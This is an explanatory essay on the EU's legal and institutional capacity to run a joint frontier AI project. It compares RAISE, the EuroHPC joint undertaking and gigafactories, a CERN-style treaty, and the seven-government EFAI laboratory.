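# Whether the European Union has the institutional competence to run a large joint AI development project

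## What a joint AI project would involve and how the Union gets its powers

The European Union is an association of 27 states that act together through common institutions in the fields their treaties allow. Since 2024, scientists, think tanks and politicians have proposed that the Union use those institutions for a large public AI project. The most ambitious proposals are for it to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether the Union has the competence to do this is a question about both its legal authority and its institutional capacity. In EU law, a "competence" is the legal authority to act in some field, which the member states grant by treaty. In ordinary English, competence is the ability to do a thing well. For a project like this one, that requires the institutional capacity to fund it, staff it and make decisions fast enough.

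A body can have the legal authority for a project or the money for it without having both. The treaties clearly allow the Union to run research programmes, and in November 2025 the Commission, its executive, used that power to launch a virtual institute for AI in science. The pilot has €107 million, according to the Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025). Reddel and Pataki (2024), in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, estimate that a world-class AI developer would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The institute has all the authority it needs, but its pilot funding is about a third of one percent of that estimate.

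The purchase of Covid-19 vaccines comes close to the reverse case, because the Union had the buying power but needed a mandate from the member states. In *Europe's Choice*, her programme for a second term as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen (2024) presented the supply of vaccines to every member state at the same time as a model of what the Union can do when it uses its size. But the treaties mostly limit the Union to supporting national action on human health, so the governments had to agree that the Commission would buy on their behalf.

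Legal power and practical ability are easy to confuse. A treaty article that permits a project is not evidence that the EU institutions could run it, and the Union gains no new legal powers by running a supercomputer programme well.

### What the project would have to do

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Skilled people combine them. The developer first designs the model's structure and chooses the data it will learn from. The model is then trained on vast amounts of data, which takes more computing power than any other part of development. The developer improves the model with further rounds of training before putting it to use.

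The project would therefore first have to obtain chips and the electricity to run them. According to the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), the best of the Union's publicly funded AI supercomputers had up to 25,000 advanced processors in April 2025, while the next generation of models would need more than 100,000. That is the planned size of an AI gigafactory, a type of computing centre for which the Union opened a call in July 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki asked for some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which combines two AI processors with a conventional one, on at most five sites with fast connections between them. They wanted to match the leading companies by 2026. That year is nearly over, and they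 warned that catching up would cost more the longer Europe waited, so their figures are better read as a minimum than as a current estimate.

The next step, hiring, may be harder. Reddel and Pataki cite a study that places 55% of top AI talent in the United States and the United Kingdom. They propose recruiting a few scientists whom others will follow, as the British and American AI safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. They also want somebody from industry who has already built a large cluster of AI chips, because they think European infrastructure is chronically late. To hire any of these people, a public body would have to outbid the richest companies in the world.

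The project would also have to protect what it produces. Sastry and colleagues point out that a trained model, unlike a data centre, is easy to copy, so a thief could get one without paying for the computing power used to train it. Reddel and Pataki propose tiers of access, with open research at the lowest tier and tight security for sensitive work.

Last, somebody would have to decide who may use the models and on what terms. A 2024 design by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the Brussels think tank where Reddel and Pataki worked on the idea, combines a single hub for researchers with one to five computing sites. It lets private companies invest after screening and shares the benefits among the participating governments and businesses. In Reddel and Pataki's own version, members hold shares and receive dividends from the models the project sells. These terms also matter legally, because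 the treaties treat research and industry quite differently, and a laboratory that pays dividends looks more like a company than like a research programme that publishes its findings.

European developers would start behind their American and Chinese competitors. In late 2026 the most capable public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese laboratories are some months behind them but lead among models whose weights anyone can download. An EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

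### From "CERN for AI" to RAISE

Advocates cite CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. European governments founded it by treaty in the 1950s to do research that none of them could do alone. In April 2024 the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, a panel that advises the Commission, recommended a "CERN for AI". Science|Business (2024) reported that the panel wanted a facility for academic research that would give university scientists the computing power and data to build AI tools for their own fields. Critics found the plan too narrow and too thinly spread across Europe, and noted that it had no concrete budget.

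Three months later von der Leyen took up the comparison, promising in her programme a European AI Research Council where Europe could "pool all of our resources", as CERN does for physics. The one-sentence promise included no budget or legal form and left open whether the council would build models. Details were still scarce in September, when The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024) surveyed the idea. The think tank's researchers had meanwhile begun to propose a much larger institution than the scientific advisers wanted, one that would train general-purpose models in competition with the leading companies. In October Reddel and Pataki compared its cost to a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the Union's seven-year research programme.

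So almost from the start, the label covered both a shared facility for scientists who use AI and a laboratory that builds frontier models. Much of the later disappointment comes from people who thought they had been promised the laboratory but got the shared facility.

The European Commission's action plan of April 2025 then split the comparison with CERN between two projects. CERN's ambition became the inspiration for the gigafactories, which are facilities that house large numbers of chips. The AI Research Council became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which "could pool resources" for scientists who develop AI or apply it. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), a notice on a website for researchers, still described RAISE as a "CERN for AI" that October, although it was by then planned as a virtual institute rather than a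 physical laboratory like CERN.

The RAISE pilot began on 3 November 2025. Of its €107 million, €75 million goes to networks that train and attract researchers. A separate €600 million from Horizon Europe is to buy computing time on the gigafactories, which the Union had not yet invited anyone to build. Together, the pilot and the computing time come to about €700 million, or some 2% of what Reddel and Pataki thought a frontier developer would need. The European Commission said RAISE would advance frontier AI as well as science that uses AI. It also aimed to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion, but that money is for research across the programme.

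RAISE has grown slowly since. At the end of August 2026 it was still in its pilot phase and was recruiting an academic advisory board, according to era.gv.at's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). In October the Commission added a scheme under which companies and foundations pledge models, computing time, data or training to researchers. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French developer Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first to sign up. Under the same initiative, Mistral and CERN agreed to build what they describe as the largest foundation model in physics, a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to particular tasks. This work is useful and close to what the scientific advisers asked for in 2024, but RAISE is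 not a frontier laboratory. The complaint in the title of Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* seems fair on the narrow point of what the words "CERN for AI" led people to expect.

The Commission intends to develop RAISE further under the Union's next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034. It is not yet settled who would govern it then. CFG expected that key decisions would need the support of at least 14 member states. In the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), seven governments and the Commission announced a separate research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI).

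The smallness of RAISE is evidence about money and political will. It tells us very little about what the treaties would allow.

### Conferral and the kinds of competence

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) (consolidated text, European Union, 2020), the Union may act only within the powers that the member states have conferred on it, and all other powers stay with them. Lawyers call this the principle of conferral. A national government, by contrast, can usually take up a new task unless its constitution forbids it. The Union needs a particular treaty article, called the legal basis, for each act, and that article also sets the procedure for adopting the act.

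Article 5 adds two tests for using a power that the Union has. Under subsidiarity, which applies wherever the power is not the Union's alone, the Union should act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can do better because of the action's scale or effects. Under proportionality, the Union may do no more than the aim requires. Reddel and Pataki argue that the best chips cost too much for any single European country or company, which gives a frontier project a decent case on subsidiarity. That case would be weaker if a few governments showed that they could build a frontier laboratory together.

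The second main treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), sorts the Union's powers into categories. None of its lists includes artificial intelligence, so a project must fall under another heading. The table shows the relevant headings, taken from Articles 2 to 6 of the European Union (2020) consolidated text.

| Kind of competence | Fields relevant to an AI project | Effect on the member states |
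| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive (Article 3) | Competition rules for the internal market; trade policy | Only the Union may legislate, unless it empowers the states to do so |
| Shared (Article 4(2)) | Internal market; energy; trans-European networks | States may legislate only so far as the Union has not |
| Shared, with a special rule (Article 4(3)) | Research; technological development; space | The Union may run programmes, and the states remain free to run theirs |
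| Supporting (Article 6) | Industry; education and vocational training | The Union may support, coordinate or supplement national action, but may not harmonise national laws |

In an ordinary shared field, such as the internal market, once the Union has regulated something, member states may no longer regulate it differently. Article 4(3) makes an exception for research and technological development. The Union may "define and implement programmes" in these areas, but doing so must not prevent member states from exercising their own powers.

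This makes a joint AI project legally easier, because no government has to give up anything. France or Germany could vote for a European laboratory and go on paying for a national one. But while the treaty lets the Union build its own laboratory, the Union cannot use its research power to order a state to close its national programme or hand over its researchers and supercomputers. Any pooling of resources would have to be voluntary, as it is at CERN.

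For industry, however, Article 6 lets the Union only support, coordinate or supplement what the member states do, and Article 2(5) bars it from replacing differing national laws with a common one (harmonisation). Dermine and Patrin (2024) call this a "weak competence" in *Legal Foundations for a New EU Industrial Policy*, and add that measures under Article 173 TFEU, the treaty's article on industry, may not distort competition.

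The ban on harmonisation would restrict the project less than it first appears. A laboratory mainly needs chips, staff and money, and it can get all of those without any change to national law. The ban would matter if the project also needed common rules, for instance on permits for data centres or access to data, but even then the Union might use a different treaty article. Dermine and Patrin show that it has often done this. The European Chips Act, which supports the semiconductor industry, rests on the Union's power over the internal market, where harmonisation is allowed. The condition about competition looks more problematic. A public laboratory that sold its models would be a subsidised rival to Europe's own AI companies, which would probably object.

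Dermine and Patrin consider the workarounds inadequate because policies borrowed from neighbouring fields serve industrial aims only in part and do not form one coherent policy. They would rather revise the treaties to make industry a properly shared competence. But their argument concerns industrial policy as a whole. A single project with a strong research purpose can have a firmer legal basis, provided that it remains recognisably a research project. This is hard to judge for a frontier model, because the same trained system can be both a scientific result and a commercial product.

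Article 4 TEU, which is separate from these lists, also limits the Union's powers by leaving national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The project would have to vet its staff and protect its models from foreign intelligence services, and it would depend for much of this on national agencies that are not accountable to the Union.

### Who would do what

Article 13 TEU lists seven institutions (European Union, 2020, consolidated text). Six of them would be involved in an AI project at different stages, and the European Central Bank would have no obvious part.

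The European Council brings together the heads of state or government, normally decides by consensus and cannot legislate. It would give the project political approval and take up disputes that ministers had failed to settle. The Commission, which in most cases is the only body that may propose an EU law, would draft the act founding the project and then manage the Union's share of the money. It would therefore be the project's main advocate and, once the project existed, one of its supervisors.

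The draft would go to the Council, which consists of one minister from each government and is a different body from the European Council. The Council would adopt the founding act, usually by a qualified majority of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. The directly elected European Parliament would decide on the project's annual funds jointly with the Council, but it would have an equal say over the founding act only if the chosen legal basis gave it one.

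The Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, would examine whether the project had spent EU money lawfully and sensibly. The Court of Justice would rule on any claim that the act establishing the project went beyond the Union's powers, and a single member government could bring such a claim.

None of the six hires machine-learning engineers or runs data centres on the scale required, so the project would need its own body. This could be a joint undertaking for research, which Article 187 TFEU already allows the Union to set up.

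## The view that the Union can run the project through a joint undertaking

Some supporters of a European laboratory think the Union could build one under the present treaties, using a type of body it already has. They make their fullest case in the Centre for Future Generations' report *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). They argue that European efforts have not had enough computing power, money or concentrated talent, and that a single large institution could bring these together. They want it to be public because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliable. The think tank's earlier report, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), warned against relying on foreign, profit-driven companies to solve that problem.

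The laboratory would not have to beat the American companies in its first years. Petropoulos and colleagues want an institution that could one day build the most advanced systems and that helps Europe's economy and security in the meantime. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, succeeded with comparatively few resources, which suggested to them that newcomers could still catch up by finding better training methods. Chinese laboratories have since stayed within months of the leaders, which supports the point, though none of them is a new public body.

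### What a joint undertaking is

The consolidated text of Article 187 TFEU allows the Union to set up "joint undertakings or any other structure necessary for the efficient execution of" its programmes of research, technological development and demonstration. A joint undertaking must therefore serve a research programme, and the Union could not use the article simply to found a software company. But the article leaves the body's internal organisation almost entirely open, and "any other structure" would also cover a laboratory that was not a joint undertaking.

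Under Article 188, the Council adopts the founding regulation and only has to consult the Parliament and the Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups. Petropoulos and colleagues write that the Commission establishes joint undertakings. This slip leaves out a real hurdle, since enough national governments must vote for the laboratory in the Council before it can exist.

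Horizon Europe, which would probably fund part of the project, also supports looser partnerships that need no new EU body. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)87* (2021), which gives the Commission's reasons for a 2021 proposal, states that the programme lets the Union create a joint undertaking only where those partnerships would not achieve the aim. A frontier laboratory should meet this further condition easily, since some organisation has to own the chips and employ the researchers.

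The closest existing example is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which buys supercomputers and shares them among European users. The Union created it in 2018 and gave it a new founding regulation in 2021, available on EUR-Lex. EuroHPC has legal personality in every member state, so it can own property and go to court in its own name. Its members are the Union, the participating states, and private members representing companies and research organisations. Countries outside the Union can join if they are associated with Horizon Europe or with the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology. A separate 2021 regulation set up nine joint undertakings under common rules and also admits international organisations, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)87*.

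In 2021 the Union promised EuroHPC up to €3.08 billion, on condition that the participating states together put in at least as much. Private members contribute largely in kind, through the costs they bear themselves when they take part in joint projects. Companies can also join EuroHPC in buying a supercomputer designed for industrial users. EuroHPC spends its money on research grants and machines, and the Union and the states receive computing time in proportion to what they paid.

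A joint undertaking also has an end date. EuroHPC's is 31 December 2033, but the seven-year budget behind it runs out sooner, so it must launch its last calls for projects and purchases by the end of 2027, or 2028 in justified cases. EuroHPC owns its largest machines until they are fully depreciated. If it closes before then, the centre hosting a machine must pay for its remaining value. A laboratory would need a different rule for its models, because the members could copy them rather than divide them.

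The end date fits poorly with the long-term funding, like CERN's, that Petropoulos and colleagues also ask for. CERN's member states commit for at least seven years, and the organisation has no expiry date. A joint undertaking for AI could outlast one EU budget only if the Council kept renewing it, as it renewed EuroHPC in 2021.

### The proposed laboratory

Petropoulos and colleagues would have a board of national political representatives govern the project. Each participating country would nominate one member, subject to approval by a supermajority. Voting power would depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint and could replace the executive director, set the terms of membership, and approve important decisions on enlarging programmes or releasing models, but it would not manage daily work. They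 prefer politicians to scientists or EU officials because AI is, in their view, becoming a geopolitical matter, so governments would seek influence over the laboratory anyway and should do so openly.

The Commission might get one seat on this board, to break ties. The Union has a much stronger position in EuroHPC, where it holds half the votes on gigafactories and nothing passes without it. Although the laboratory would legally be an EU body, national governments would control it. The Commission and the Parliament would have to accept this while paying a large part of the cost, and Petropoulos and colleagues do not explain why they would agree.

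Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. A Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's main strategic choices and publish some of its findings. It would also write a plan for changing the laboratory's governance if conditions set in advance were met. For example, the plan could require wider security clearances or more central control if models became dangerous enough. A Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which programmes to enlarge and which models to release, and check whether the laboratory followed its safety rules.

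The research would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency, now called DARPA, that funded the forerunner of the internet. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had recommended this model in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. The model's main feature is the programme director, a technical expert who takes on one ambitious problem and decides largely alone whom to fund and whom to work with. In the Centre for Future Generations' version, candidates would spend three months defending a plan before the leadership and independent experts, and those who succeeded would have five to seven years to carry it out. The Centre would be satisfied if about one in ten programmes met their goals, provided the successes were large enough.

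This method suits research that many universities and companies can do in parallel. But training a large model requires one team working closely together for a long time, often in a secure facility, so the report adds a second track of in-house teams at a central site. The combination is also politically shrewd, because every government will want some of the money spent at home, and the distributed programmes would allow that without splitting up the team that trains the largest models.

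Juijn and colleagues used a five-level security scale from the American think tank RAND to set the protection for the two tiers of access. The lower tier would be protected at levels 1 and 2, enough to stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. Models with dangerous capabilities would go into an upper tier at levels 3 and 4, which should stop criminal syndicates and most standard operations by the leading state-level attackers. The design stops short of level 5, which is meant to withstand those attackers' top-priority operations, although the laboratory's models would be an obvious target for such operations if it ever reached the frontier.

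The rules for releasing models follow the same logic. The laboratory would publish its early models openly. Approved companies could license models that were too risky to publish, and the laboratory would run the most dangerous models itself and sell access to them. It would reserve at least a quarter of its computing and staff budget for basic research, such as work on what happens inside a model, so that quick commercial results don't crowd such work out.

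Membership would extend beyond the Union from the start. The report names the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as natural founding members, along with the countries of the European Economic Area, which take part in the EU's internal market. London, Zurich and Toronto are major centres of AI research, and all three governments could contribute funding. Full members would vote and have access to the upper security tier. Other countries could join for a smaller fee and work only on less sensitive research. The board could suspend or expel a member that passed on technology without permission.

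### Six models and seven requirements

To find a legal form for the laboratory, the think tank commissioned The Good Lobby, a European non-profit organisation, to compare six existing institutions against seven requirements. The laboratory must be able to hire flexibly, do commercial work as well as research, share the benefits among contributors, and take money from the Union, governments and companies. It must also remain under public control while working with companies, admit like-minded countries from outside the Union as full members, and start soon after the formal proposal.

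| Model | Kind of body, as the report classes it | The report's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CERN | Intergovernmental organisation | Takes too long to set up |
| Euratom, the European atomic energy community | Intergovernmental organisation | Same objection as for CERN |
| European Research Council, which funds individual researchers | EU legal entity | Cannot act as a legal entity, do joint research with companies or support commercial work |
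| European Research Infrastructure Consortium, a form for shared scientific facilities | EU legal entity | No separate reason |
| Imec, a Belgian centre for chip research | National non-profit | No separate reason |
| EuroHPC | EU legal entity (joint undertaking) | Best fit, if adapted |

The objection to CERN's form is serious, because a new international organisation normally needs a treaty that each founding state must ratify. The case against the European Research Council is somewhat inconsistent, since the report first lists it as a legal entity and then says it cannot act as one. But a body that awards grants is a poor model for a laboratory with its own staff and machines.

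Oddly, the report gives no separate reason for passing over the research consortia and Imec. Imec matters most here because a non-profit organisation under national law needs no Council vote and is not subject to EU staff rules, which would help with two of the seven requirements. EFAI is also meant to be a non-profit laboratory.

The comparison is also uneven. The report rejects the European Research Council because of the limits of its present structure, but accepts the joint undertaking "provided it is customized" to the laboratory's needs. Most institutional forms would compare better if their rules could be changed first. How much a joint undertaking's rules would have to change depends on the requirement.

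EuroHPC already meets the funding requirement. It takes money from the Union, governments and companies, although the Union's share depends on the states matching it. It also has private partners while remaining under public control, since only the Union and the participating states sit on its governing board, and industry and academia advise. A joint AI laboratory could copy both arrangements almost unchanged.

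A joint undertaking meets the requirement for speed in its legal setup. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. The 2021 regulation also took ten months, according to European Sources Online's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). But the infrastructure can arrive long after the regulation takes effect. EuroHPC's first regulation took effect in October 2018, and its first supercomputer opened only in 2021, around the time Agence Europe published *Political agreement in EU Council on EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*.

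Petropoulos and colleagues say that a joint undertaking can offer competitive salaries and that EuroHPC restricted itself voluntarily. But the clause they link to, which applies the Union's ordinary staff rules to EuroHPC, is part of EuroHPC's founding regulation. The Council would have to write a different clause for the proposed laboratory, and their report gives no example of a joint undertaking that has one.

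Commercial work raises a similar difficulty. The 2021 EuroHPC regulation, published on EUR-Lex, provides for only "some limited economic activities for commercial purposes", which in practice means selling some computing time at market prices. Under the regulation, EuroHPC should also avoid crowding out private investment. Most users who get free computing time must share what they learn, with an exception for small companies' private innovation. The proposed laboratory would do much more commercial work than EuroHPC does. It would license closed models to companies, rent out spare computing power and perhaps sell access to its most capable systems.

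The law allows the members to share profits, but not by default. Petropoulos and colleagues rely on a rule in the regulation on the nine joint undertakings, under which members receive no surplus while the undertaking exists unless the governing board decides otherwise. EuroHPC's practice of giving its contributors computing time in return may be a better precedent. A laboratory could similarly give its members access to models, without first making a profit.

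The hardest requirement to meet may be full membership for countries outside the Union. Their participation is legally possible: the United Kingdom joined EuroHPC in 2024, and Canada pays €99.3 million to take part in Horizon Europe. But EuroHPC's supercomputers must be located in an EU member state, and only the Union and EU member states vote when its board adopts the gigafactory programme and selects the winners. The United Kingdom therefore has no say in the part of EuroHPC's work that is closest to frontier AI. Petropoulos and colleagues want the United Kingdom to be an equal partner with access to the most sensitive models. So far, EU governments have restricted outside countries' participation more as the technology has become more strategic.

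The wording of Article 187 does not forbid the changes the laboratory would need. The Good Lobby therefore has reasonable legal grounds for preferring a joint undertaking, but it assumes that the governments in the Council would agree to looser rules on pay, commerce and foreign members than they have accepted for EuroHPC.

### From supercomputers to gigafactories

Supporters can answer that the Council has rewritten EuroHPC's rules before. EuroHPC began by buying supercomputers for general scientific and industrial use, and the 2021 regulation added quantum computers and larger supercomputers. Artificial intelligence appeared there mainly as one of several technologies the machines would serve.

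The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) made the first change aimed at AI in June 2024. It created "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with a data centre and specialists who help people use it. It defined the new machines as ones designed primarily for training large general-purpose models and for new AI applications. The Council noted in the preamble that the old regulation did not permit this kind of support, so it had to amend the law. EuroHPC would buy and own the machines, and the Union would pay up to half the cost of buying and running them.

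These centres were still too small for frontier models. The Centre for Future Generations calculated that the €400 million spending cap for a single AI factory would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, when OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. In January 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added the gigafactories, which are to handle very large models from development to everyday use by large numbers of people. The Council again relied on Article 187, and every government voted in favour, according to the Council's notice of the result, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026).

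That unanimous vote is the best evidence for the supporters' view. Within five years, and without changing the treaties, the member states turned a body for shared scientific computers into a partner in commercial-scale AI centres. The vote shows that no government was prepared to vote against this use of the research article, although the Court of Justice has the final say on what the treaty permits.

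But the Union's share of the machines shrank as EuroHPC's mandate grew. EuroHPC owns the AI factories' supercomputers outright. The Union pays at most 17% of the investment in a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match that. A consortium, which normally includes private companies, pays the rest and all the running costs, and manages the centre. EuroHPC owns only the part that the Union paid for, or the Union instead buys computing time in advance.

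Each gigafactory has a public body, made up of the Commission and the paying states, that must approve a few major changes, including a new owner, a significant change of purpose, and access for foreign entities that might threaten the Union's interests. The consortium decides everything else. If the Union applied the same rules to a frontier laboratory, private partners would make most of the decisions, but Petropoulos and colleagues want companies to have only an advisory role. The widening of EuroHPC's mandate therefore shows that the legal form can be adapted, though the governments adapted it in a way that favours private control.

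### Whether computing centres are a precedent for a laboratory

A sceptic can object that none of these changes turned EuroHPC into a developer of AI models. It buys machines, helps pay for others and decides who may use them. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2024) described the AI factories as a service for users who want to train models. The people who design the models and decide when they are ready work elsewhere. Building a computing centre takes different skills from running a research team, so EuroHPC's success at the first is weak evidence that it could do the second.

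Supporters can fairly reply that Article 187 is about carrying out research programmes, and that a laboratory studying how to make AI reliable fits those words at least as well as a data centre does. If the Council can use the article for a gigafactory, it should be able to use it for researchers. The laboratory would also have its own founding regulation, so EuroHPC's limits would apply only if the Council copied them. Selling finished models to the public is a separate legal problem.

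Besides buying hardware, EuroHPC has been able to fund research on new algorithms and software since 2021. According to the preamble to the 2024 amendment, it will also develop AI applications for its own machines. Since January 2026 it has been able to run a Europe-wide competition for projects that build open frontier models, with free computing time as the prize. Public authorities, scientists and companies across Europe would get wide access to the resulting models. This competition is the closest EU law has come to a public programme for frontier AI, but EuroHPC would pick the team and supply the computers, while the winners would train the model.

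The reply about practical ability is weaker. Juijn and colleagues wrote that "at its heart, CERN for AI is an infrastructure project", and their budget supports this, with more than three-quarters going to chips, connections and buildings. On that view, EuroHPC already has experience with most of the work. But Juijn and colleagues also say that the project will fail if it cannot attract the right people. They planned for 3,000 staff, while EuroHPC had 36 in 2023, according to a Court of Auditors passage that Petropoulos and colleagues quote.

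The Centre for Future Generations does not claim that EuroHPC could do the work as it stands. It criticises the AI factories for having no targeted research strategy and a governance system unsuited to increasingly capable AI, and it calls EuroHPC's administrative troubles a cautionary tale. It wants to keep the legal form but change how the undertaking is run. That position is coherent, but it means that EuroHPC is a precedent only for the form. EuroHPC's history gives good reason to think that the Council could lawfully create an AI research laboratory within a year, but it offers no example of an EU joint undertaking that has hired a team of leading AI researchers and left them to train a model.

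## The view that a group of governments should run it

Other supporters of a European laboratory think that the governments that want one should found it themselves, outside or alongside the Union's institutions. They may accept that the Union has the legal authority to fund AI research, but they doubt its institutional capacity because its budgets run for only seven years at a time and its plans have to suit 27 governments with different interests. A smaller group could choose its own partners and write its own rules on voting and pay.

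Hoos and Irgens made this case in the Science|Business article in which they accused the Commission of playing with words. They are the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. In February 2025 von der Leyen had called the gigafactory partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris Action Summit*. Hoos and Irgens replied that the gigafactories are a series of supercomputers and that the Commission's plan for AI in science is largely a bundle of research calls. They argued that neither has what made CERN work, starting with a binding treaty among governments.

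Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success to six features. A treaty gives it political legitimacy. It is independent of industry, of any single country and of bodies such as the Commission, and it takes only public money. Each member country appoints a scientific and a political delegate to the governing body. Funding is large and lasts for decades. Most of the work happens in one place. Researchers come for a while and then go home with what they have learned. Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of EU member states and like-minded countries to commit to an AI centre with the same features.

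Several of these features do not need a treaty, since a joint undertaking could also have a single site, visiting researchers and scientists on its board. The main arguments for leaving the Union's framework are therefore that a treaty among governments would make the project independent of the Commission and give it money that does not depend on the next EU budget.

### What the CERN convention provides

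Twelve governments signed the CERN convention in July 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. It puts a council of governments in charge. Each member state may send two delegates but has one vote, however much it pays. The council decides ordinary questions by simple majority and the budget by two-thirds of the states voting. It appoints a director-general by a two-thirds vote of all member states, and neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from a government.

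Members contribute in proportion to their national income, on a scale that the council revises every three years. The convention does not fix the total budget, but once two-thirds of the voting members approve one, the states that voted against it must also pay their shares. This duty to pay is the best argument for a treaty. EuroHPC has no equivalent, since the Union's contribution there depends on states choosing to match it.

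New members can join CERN only if every existing member agrees. Leaving is easier than Hoos and Irgens' praise of the treaty suggests. The founders could not withdraw during the first seven years, but since then a member has only had to give notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain later returned. CERN has lasted partly because its members have wanted to keep it, and a treaty alone would not guarantee the same commitment to an AI laboratory.

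Parts of the convention would suit frontier AI poorly. It requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available, and it rules out work for military purposes. A laboratory that kept its most dangerous models in a secure tier would need a different purpose clause. Equal votes might also be hard to keep. Particle physics yields little that a government can sell, so large countries have tolerated paying much more than small ones for the same vote. If the laboratory's models were valuable, large countries would probably ask for votes in proportion to their contributions, as the Centre for Future Generations proposed for its own design.

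A frontier AI developer would also need much more money than CERN. CERN's members contribute a total of roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. Reddel and Pataki's estimate for a frontier developer comes to more than €10 billion a year, so governments using CERN's funding method would have to raise around eight or nine times as much as they do for CERN.

### From the European Frontier AI Initiative to EFAI

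The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the closest thing to such a coalition so far. Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The Élysée statement of 2 December 2026 presents it as their initiative "with the European Commission" and as a way to combine public computing capacity with private investment.

EFAI seems to be the new name of the European Frontier AI Initiative, a project with the same initials. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that France, Germany and the Commission were leading that project, which they had announced in November 2025. It was due to launch in late March 2026. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, written before that date, quotes the sponsors' promise of the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world". The sponsors offered researchers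 competitive salaries and scientific freedom, and planned to hand promising ventures to private investors once those investors were ready to pay for them.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, described an internal document with four early research priorities: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards; agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself; AI for physical machines; and world models, which predict how an environment will change. The laboratory was to do research that companies would not yet pay for and to help new firms start. In February, less than two months before the planned launch, its sponsors had still not settled its funding, location or leadership.

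The Commission's AI Office invited developers, investors and industrial companies to an expert forum connected with the initiative. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* set the first meeting for 23 April, after the laboratory was due to launch. The laboratory launched in December, about eight months late. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations. If that date holds, the project will have taken about a year and a half from announcement to opening.

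Reports of the launch describe EFAI's purpose differently. Telecompaper calls it a laboratory for frontier AI models. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026) emphasises new kinds of AI architecture, such as models of the physical world, and Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) mentions only a collaboration to foster start-ups. These aims are compatible, and all appeared in the February plans. Together they suggest a research institute that looks for a new method and passes it on to companies. That is a reasonable choice for a latecomer, but it differs from training ever-larger models to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic.

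EFAI also has an advisory committee. One member is Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

### What EFAI's resources would buy

Telecompaper puts EFAI's initial funding at more than €1 billion. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, while the public side supplies computing time. The pledges come to €160 million a year. Even €1 billion would be about 3% of what Reddel and Pataki thought a frontier developer would need over three years.

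Unlike CERN, EFAI relies on private money. Hoos and Irgens count purely public funding among the reasons for CERN's independence, and no treaty obliges EFAI's donors to keep paying after five years. But the founders did not have to raise €800 million from seven national budgets, which might have taken much longer.

The public contribution is 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA. A GPU is the type of processor that does most AI computing, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. The figure needs some caution because Le Fil IA is a news service whose summaries are written by AI and published without prior human review.

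A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours are equivalent to about 11,400 chips running without a break:

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400

EFAI could therefore use roughly a ninth of a gigafactory's planned 100,000 chips, and would have less than half the capacity of the Union's largest public AI supercomputer as of April 2025. The comparison is rough, because an hour on a new chip can be worth several hours on an old one.

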